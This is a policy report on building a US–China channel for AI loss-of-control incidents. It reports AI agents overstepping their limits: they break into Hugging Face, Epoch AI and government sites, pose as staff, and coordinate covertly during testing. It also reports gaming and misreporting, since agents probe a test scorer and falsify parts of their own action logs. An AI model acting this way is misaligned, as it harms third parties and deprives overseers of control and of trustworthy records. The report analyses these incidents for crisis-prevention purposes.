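# Communication between states during AI loss-of-control incidents: what technical talks need to cover

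## Why an AI accident in one country can look like an attack on another

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to work on software, analyse data and search for security flaws. An agent with an internet connection can reach a foreign server as easily as a local one, and during 2026 agents repeatedly entered computers without authorisation. If such a computer belongs to a foreign government, or to a hospital or power company that the government feels bound to protect, an engineering failure becomes a matter between states. That government has to decide quickly, with little evidence, whether somebody has attacked it. A wrong decision could do the most harm between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

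In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator authorised, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. An incident does not count if an engineer switches off the overstepping agent a minute later. Usage of the term varies. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that the Chinese side alone uses many definitions of "loss of control".

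Once an agent has crossed a border, the governments have several jobs that are easy to confuse. Attribution means working out which system, organisation or state caused the incident, and whether anyone intended it. Deconfliction means exchanging facts so that two states do not misread or obstruct each other's actions, for instance when both are trying to shut down the same agents. De-escalation means lowering the chance of retaliation or armed conflict. A government can get attribution right and still retaliate because it is angry or thinks the other side was reckless.

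Technical and political channels also connect different people. A technical channel connects specialists who can describe, check and help stop an incident, while a political channel connects leaders, ministers, diplomats or commanders, who convey intentions and decisions. An engineer can tell a foreign counterpart that the strange traffic came from a test, but the engineer's government should use the political channel to say whether it will use what the agent copied.

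### Four causes that leave the same traces

If a ministry's security staff find that an outsider has used stolen passwords, run commands on their servers and copied files, any of four things may have happened.

- An accident in testing: a developer sets its agents an exercise, and the agents carry the exercise onto somebody else's machines.
- A malfunction in use: a customer gives a finished product an ordinary job, and the agent does damage that neither customer nor developer wanted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered the US broadcaster VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. It is a hypothetical one.
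- Misuse by criminals or other non-state actors: in November 2026 Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found and exploited software flaws with no human involved, and had attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. The attack was probably the first fully automated one, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), which relays a story from Politico.
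- A state operation: a government directs the system. One documented example concerns intimidation, with no break-in. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, reported OpenAI's finding that a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a covert campaign against dissidents abroad.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, gave VOA a coarser division, between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A government considering retaliation needs to know which of the two it faces. The victim can seldom tell from its own logs, since a stolen password looks the same whoever is using it. The evidence that would settle the question (the task somebody typed in, the agent's written reasoning, the account billed for the computing) is held by the developer or operator, quite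 possibly in another jurisdiction. The Chinese campaign came to light because OpenAI could read what the official had typed. In the French case, the use of Russian in the hackers' technical documentation would fit a criminal gang or an intelligence service equally well. A state that did order an attack would also have every reason to present it as a test gone wrong, so simply calling an incident an accident offers little reassurance.

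### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Most of the details come from two accounts published on August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

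OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company had reduced the usual safeguards to learn what the models could do, and most of the later trouble came from a research model it did not intend to release. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and agents stuck on these tasks started to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials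 for its messaging platform.

The two companies lived through those weeks quite differently.

| 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access; the significance does not reach the leaders of the July response | |
| July 4–8 | Agent activity knocks out an internal service; staff rebuild it, and testing resumes | |
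| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face while testing continues | Agents spread through several internal clusters over a weekend |
| By July 16 | OpenAI has not connected its tests with the intrusion | Staff have detected and contained the intrusion; the company publishes a notice and has told law enforcement |
| July 19 | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | |
| July 20 | Investigators connect that activity with Hugging Face | |
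| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | The chief executive says he sees no malicious intent |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face had gone public. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own credentials, because the agents had targeted OpenAI's internal network after July 13. If they had left that network alone, it is hard to say what would have prompted the company to look.

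Hugging Face at first treated the intrusion as a deliberate attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, refers to an "attacker" and to separating real damage from "decoy activity". The company did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It considered a jailbroken commercial model (one that a user has manipulated into ignoring its restrictions) and an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Either would have meant that a hostile person was behind the agents. The company did not list a test at another AI company as a possibility, although its staff were competent and had more than 17,000 recorded events and AI tools to sort through them. A national cyber agency that found the same traces in a power grid could easily make the same mistake, and it would already have a list of hostile states to suspect.

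Motive took even longer to establish. When OpenAI came forward on July 21, it said its agent had picked out Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies gave materially different descriptions of how the intrusion began. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to find answer keys. OpenAI added that most of the agents already had the correct answer and were trying to satisfy a further check, which its scorer did not make. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Nobody could have worked out these motives from the list of targets and stolen credentials.

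The August accounts have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their text. They state that, apart from redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the dates on OpenAI's side rest largely on the company's word. OpenAI's critics describe the failure more harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and that the agents had also entered other outside systems. California has since sued, and according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing, a count that no court has examined.

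The METR and Redwood inquiry found that agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, a finding that deserves more attention from anyone designing a channel between governments. The falsifications were small, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they were aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. But transcripts are about the best evidence a developer has that nobody ordered an attack, and a suspicious foreign government that learned of the falsifications would have good reason to doubt the other transcripts too.

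### Other agents, other victims

OpenAI's rival Anthropic also disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked third-party sites, as the Center for American Progress notes. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

In a case from October, an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents running on a Google model the deliberately impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. On October 20 about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark involved, looking for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs. Some posed as its staff. Epoch AI noticed and set up a line on which the agents could write to its employees. In three hours it received 487 messages there and more than 36,000 requests at a test address.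 It still could not confirm for itself which model was involved. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* stresses that the identification, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Trajectory Labs.

Some incidents have involved government systems too. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reported failed attempts to enter the two governments' websites. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian health-statistics portal.

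### From intrusion to retaliation

The fear is that a state will detect an intrusion, trace it to a company in a rival state, infer that the rival's government wanted it to happen, and prepare a response. There is good public evidence on some of these steps and none on others.

Detection is beyond dispute. Hugging Face and Epoch AI both caught agents in the act, with no help from the developer.

In every case above where the public knows whose agents were responsible, it knows because the developer or tester came forward. Hugging Face could not name the model, and Epoch AI had to take Trajectory Labs' word. Tracing an incident to a company also doesn't show whether its government was involved, and the way Washington now handles AI may make it look involved. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants both countries to slow frontier development, describes a secret,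 de facto licensing system under which the Trump administration has held back or restricted the release of American models. An official in Beijing who knows of that system might reasonably suppose that Washington also knows what the laboratories are testing. This is an inference about how the system would look from outside, and nobody has reported that Beijing has drawn it.

In the July case, Hugging Face presumed a hostile attacker but dropped the idea within five days, because OpenAI admitted responsibility and Hugging Face believed it. Whether a government would believe a rival's admission is conjecture. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, sees no clear way for Beijing or Washington to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The Center for American Progress,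 however, thinks it likely that the Chinese leadership already regards a rushed American laboratory as the greatest source of uncontrollable AI. A government that expects accidents from a rival's laboratories should be readier to recognise one. Beijing might also be quicker to blame Washington for allowing the accident, and that separate grievance could provoke its own response.

Only one public case shows a military response in preparation, and it arose because people relied on a chatbot's wrong answer, not because anyone lost control of an AI system. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an episode from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command fed a Chinese ship's manifest and some classified intelligence into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts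 for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a second look, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's account. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The story rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. If those sources are right, an AI system's error set off an armed operation against a rival's ship, and a late internal check stopped it.

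No publicly known loss-of-control incident has led to a crisis between states. The clearest case of an agent entering a government's systems involved Australia, an ally of the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Australia responded with an investigation and 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

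### The case for leaving it to the companies

A sceptic could argue from this record that companies can handle such incidents themselves. METR has logged dozens of incidents and several companies have admitted breaches, but nobody has retaliated. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, but once OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly cleared OpenAI of malice. The two firms investigated together without needing diplomats, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models without the safety filters that had hampered its analysis. The US government has leaned towards this view too. Before the September talks, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress, Washington floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The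 Center called that insufficient after the summer's incidents.

The sceptic is right that dozens of AI incidents have passed without a crisis between states. That would be strong evidence about future incidents if some of these had struck a rival state's government or infrastructure. In the public cases, the known victims were private organisations, mostly American, or the governments of the United States and its allies. There is no public record of agents from an American laboratory getting into a Chinese ministry's systems, or the reverse.

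Handling an incident between companies also depends on conditions that held in July and may not hold again. Hugging Face did not know whom to call, so contact had to wait until OpenAI recognised its own agents. The two firms shared a language and a legal system, and had business reasons to stay on good terms. A Chinese grid operator and a laboratory in San Francisco would have little of that, and both might need their governments' permission to exchange logs. Some incidents will have no responsible developer to contact. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and anyone can run an open-source model without telling the company that made it.

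## What the United States and China have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China each published a sentence promising a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel's designers have little else to work from. The two governments had tried once before, in 2023 and 2024, and the reasons that attempt failed are relevant to how long the new one might last.

### The first attempt

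Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times wrote in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The two governments agreed to hold formal talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the outcomes as modest.

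Technology officials led the American delegation in Geneva, while the Chinese delegation was led by diplomats who work on relations with the United States. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two American leads were the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology and the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China.

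Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A department responsible for relations with Washington would probably have raised export controls regardless of the agenda. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two other reasons: Beijing tends to see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability, and Chinese officials thought loss of control had little to do with how their country was using AI. All the witnesses the newspaper names are American, so a Chinese account of the failure might be quite different.

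Neither government's official statements at the time suggested that the talks had failed. Washington called them "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In August 2024 a Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, even pointed to a second round. That round apparently never took place, since Asia Society writes that the two governments had held such talks only once before.

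Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and produced the one concrete result of the period. According to the Asia Society, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The narrower version is safer to rely on, and it would allow AI to sort radar data or relay messages as long as a person makes the decision. Neither version requires the two governments to share information with each other.

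Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. The Geneva channel lapsed, along with the State Department post, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed the channel. The present effort could end in January 2029 for the same reason if the American side again depends on a few officials close to one president.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

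Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had revived the idea of an emergency channel, and that both Washington and Beijing were alarmed. Many in the American government and the AI industry regarded the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems.

That explanation fits Washington's sudden change of policy, but the evidence about Beijing is weaker. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". But he was describing their fear of never catching up, not a fear of an accident. After the summit, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) named misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as the worry both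 governments shared.

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI but left its form open. Just before the trip, a senior American official had told reporters that the shape and formality of any channel were "yet to be determined". By July, the talks were planned for September, ahead of Xi's return visit. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relaying Reuters, described them as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

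### Bessent's proposal in New York

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

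The delegations matched this time, but both sides sent trade negotiators. The official Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also placed the exchange within consultations on economic and trade issues. One advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He are senior and already negotiate with each other. However, either side could use the AI channel as a bargaining chip in tariff talks, and neither a finance ministry nor a trade negotiator would normally handle an intrusion into a power grid.

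Greer said that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls had come to dominate the discussion in Geneva, and they are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Bessent presented his proposal as a means of communication, not a treaty. Li called the talks "not bad". Stanciuc notes that Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides agreed to meet again on AI without setting a date, place or format.

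### The September texts, clause by clause

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on September 26. Each is one government's summary, not a signed joint text.

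The American clauses below are as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, but the term does not imply a system beyond human ability.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no clause on terminology |
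| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a U.S.-China SI Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" a China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

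The two texts agree on the channel except for the name of the technology, and that agreement has some value given how the Geneva talks went. The difference in names looks harmless so far. When asked about it, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", without saying that China would adopt it (quoted in NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*). But much of the AI field uses "superintelligence" (SI) for systems more capable than any human, so a government that wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that an ordinary agent was not SI. The working documents should therefore say that the two terms cover the same systems.

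The word "established" also calls for some caution, because the SI Dialogue could exist on paper for weeks before its first meeting. In September Greer described another new body, the Board of Trade, as operational, but it held its inaugural meeting, by video, on November 13, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry.

Both texts omit the core of what Bessent had proposed five days earlier. He had asked for notification and suggested a rough threshold for it, incidents that amount to national security events. The texts promise a channel but do not require anyone to use it. A government that discovered one of its companies' AI agents in a foreign ministry's systems could stay silent without breaching either text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel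 and what kind of notifications would pass through it.

The Xinhua text deals with military communication separately. After the eight numbered points, it adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also describes the AI channel and the military talks as two strands. An agent that wandered into a military network would fall under both, and the texts give no rule for choosing between them. (The older military and nuclear hotlines have their own procedures, which the next section takes up.)

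VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the result may be close to the most that the relationship can bear at present. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has also set a limit on the American side, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A shared definition of an incident would fall far short of global governance, but one that required American laboratories to report to their own government, so that it could warn Beijing, might well draw that objection.

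### What Bessent added in November

Bessent discussed the channel again on November 10, in a speech at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

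Three of the details he gave would matter to someone designing a warning channel: the incidents are serious, the warning is prompt, and each government warns about its own models. The third, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), would make the developer's home government the sender. In the Hugging Face case, a channel that worked only in that direction would have carried no warning until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, so the victim's government would also need a way to ask the other government about an incident.

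None of the three details appears in the September texts, and China's public summary does not mention model testing either. The details show what the leading American official wants, but Beijing has not publicly agreed to them. His wording has also changed, from "national security events" in September to "serious incidents" in November. A runaway agent that closed a factory for a week might well count as a serious incident but not as a national security event.

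### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for stronger communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The readout mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

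Bessent claimed a larger result, telling CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His statement, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, contains two different rules. The first requires humans in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the second requires only that SI not be autonomous "for major military actions". An air-defence system that fires on its own at an incoming drone would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese readout includes neither rule, so for now this is one participant's report of a conversation.

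If Beijing confirmed the understanding, it would cover much more than the nuclear weapons addressed in Lima. It would also apply directly to retaliation, because a person would have to approve a major strike made in response to a suspected AI attack.

The meeting also tested whether the two governments could keep AI safety separate from their dispute over chips. On November 16 Washington had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Still, in its readout China called for coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That is a better sign than anything from Geneva, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave in an open quarrel, because it comes from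 a single readout of a summit that both leaders wanted to go well.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

Neither can be established as of November 21. The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange by November 17, according to EconoTimes. VOA had expected it around or during the APEC summit. Xinhua, Reuters and The Straits Times mention no session of the dialogue in their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, but officials could have held one without announcing it. It is also unclear what would count as the exchange, because The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi itself. On that reading, the governments met their deadline, and the exchange consisted of a few remarks between the presidents.

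EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel on November 12 as still in development. A week later, The Straits Times wrote that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. That commitment is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. It is unknown whether any office on either side could send or receive a notice today.

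Trump and Xi expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to Reuters, they appear likely to focus on tariff cuts and the trade truce. It is unclear whether preparations for Miami include the AI channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test of the summits is whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements. The Board of Trade is a rough guide to how long that takes. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May, and it first met in November. On that schedule, an AI channel agreed in late September would be ready around the end of March 2027, but it needs technical staff and procedures that a trade board does not.

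### What the public texts leave open

In the published clauses, the two governments agree that they should have a channel for AI incidents. They have yet to negotiate the rest. The last two questions in this checklist come from Bessent's description of the channel and from the separate military memorandum.

| Question | September texts | Bessent's public remarks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | No definition | "National security events" in September; "serious" incidents in November |
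| Who staffs each end? | No office named | No office named |
| How soon must a government send a notice? | No deadline | "Promptly", with no number of hours or days |
| What must a notice contain? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| What must each side do after a notice? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Can the victim's government start the exchange? | Nothing specified | Each side warns about its own models; no procedure for queries |
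| Which line applies if an agent enters a military system? | Separate AI and military tracks, with no rule connecting them | No rule given |

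## How existing crisis lines work and why a technical channel differs

The United States has had crisis lines to Moscow since 1963 and to Beijing since 1998. The people who set them up had to settle much of what the September texts leave open, including who answers, what a message contains and how fast it has to travel. Moscow has generally used its lines in a crisis, but Beijing has mostly left calls unanswered.

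### The Moscow–Washington hotline

On June 20, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*. The memorandum required each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. Each side wrote in its own language and translated the messages it received. A radio circuit served as a backup in case the telegraph cable failed.

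The first hotline carried only text, a message took a few minutes to transmit, and the American terminal was in the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The red telephone in the Oval Office is a myth. Each team at the Pentagon had two translators and a teletype operator (Vergun, 2013, *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*). The planners had considered a telephone but feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*).

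Operators on both sides have tested the link every hour since it opened. Early on, one American translator sent passages from a geography schoolbook because they contained nothing that might offend the Soviets. In 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines for maps and charts, and a separate text line for operators to coordinate transmissions. This text line is a small technical channel inside the political one. The fax service began in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*. In 2013 the American staff still exchanged written messages with their Russian counterparts every day, KSL reported.

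Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War. The episode most like an AI incident came on June 8, 1967, after Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack over the hotline, and American diplomats repeated the news through the embassies. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so, and the attack, which might have alarmed Moscow, caused no further trouble.

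Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military", if Washington failed to make Israel observe the ceasefire. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to level-headed American replies. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, still considers such lines an insurance policy worth having, although states can use them to threaten as well as to reassure.

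The hotline was also faster than the diplomacy around it. On June 6 Johnson's reply reached Moscow 43 minutes after the two countries' ambassadors began meeting in New York, too late to change the Soviet negotiating position. On June 10 a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but by the time they met for lunch, his report could no longer affect events. This mismatch could be larger in an AI incident. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, and until then an American president would have had no information to share.

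### The Incidents at Sea agreement

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at close range for much of the 1960s. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated a remedy in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The two governments signed the agreement in May 1972. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes it to Moscow's concession in dropping the idea of fixed distances between ships and accepting general rules of conduct instead.

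The procedures are slow by design. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, and reports incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review what went wrong.

The annual review has changed how the navies behave. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

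The review nearly lapsed in 1980, when the head of the US Navy considered postponing the session due in Moscow on May 12. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded his superiors not to postpone. Cifrino argued that a postponement would let Moscow claim a breach of the agreement and insist on renegotiating it, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social events. Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

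Cifrino's second argument describes a feature worth copying. The agreement gives an aggrieved side somewhere to press its complaint, so it has a reason to attend even when it is angry. The reviews also continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The two navies met in June 2016, in July 2017, and on May 25, 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). There is less evidence for the years since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

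### Risk reduction centres and cyber lines

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Duty officers there exchange written notices under arms control agreements, such as advance warnings of missile launches, without needing a call between leaders. These routine notices keep the centres in practice. A State Department official directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which presents provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

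The two countries extended this arrangement to cyber incidents in June 2013, with three links at different levels. Their computer emergency teams could exchange technical details of malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could carry formal questions about worrying cyber incidents. A secure voice line connected the White House cyber coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Engineers could therefore escalate an incident to people close to the president through established routes. This design makes the arrangement the most useful precedent for an AI channel, but its public record is much thinner than the hotline's, so it is harder to judge how well it has worked.

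The United States and China set up a hotline on cybercrime and related issues in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) mentions its creation but no occasion on which anyone used it. Since 2024 the United Nations has also kept a directory in which participating states name a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. Such a directory would solve the problem Hugging Face had in July, when it didn't know whom to call. But it doesn't require the contacts to know anything about AI agents or to have permission to discuss them.

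### The American lines to Beijing

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a line between leaders in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998. Clinton said it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). The two defence ministries added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Chinese defence officials told China Daily that the ministries expected it to provide instant contact, "especially in emergencies". Robert Gates, the US Defense Secretary, made the first call in April 2008, and the two sides added video in 2015.

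Most of the record below comes from Freeman and McFarland.

| Date | Event | American attempt at contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Clinton calls Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days; Beijing suspends military contacts |
| 2001 | A US reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The US ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
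| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | Radio messages to the vessel | The crew acknowledge the messages, then ignore them |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley uses the Defense Telephone Link | He reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin seek their counterparts | Neither gets through |
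| February 2023 | A US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin uses the Defense Telephone Link | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declines the call |

Pacific Forum writes that nobody used the leaders' hotline in the 2001 crisis, although Karson and Koh count the crisis as a failure of that hotline. The 12-hour wait (24 hours, according to Pacific Forum) was for the Foreign Ministry to answer an ambassador's call. Better equipment would have made no difference, because the ministry had a working telephone and chose not to answer it.

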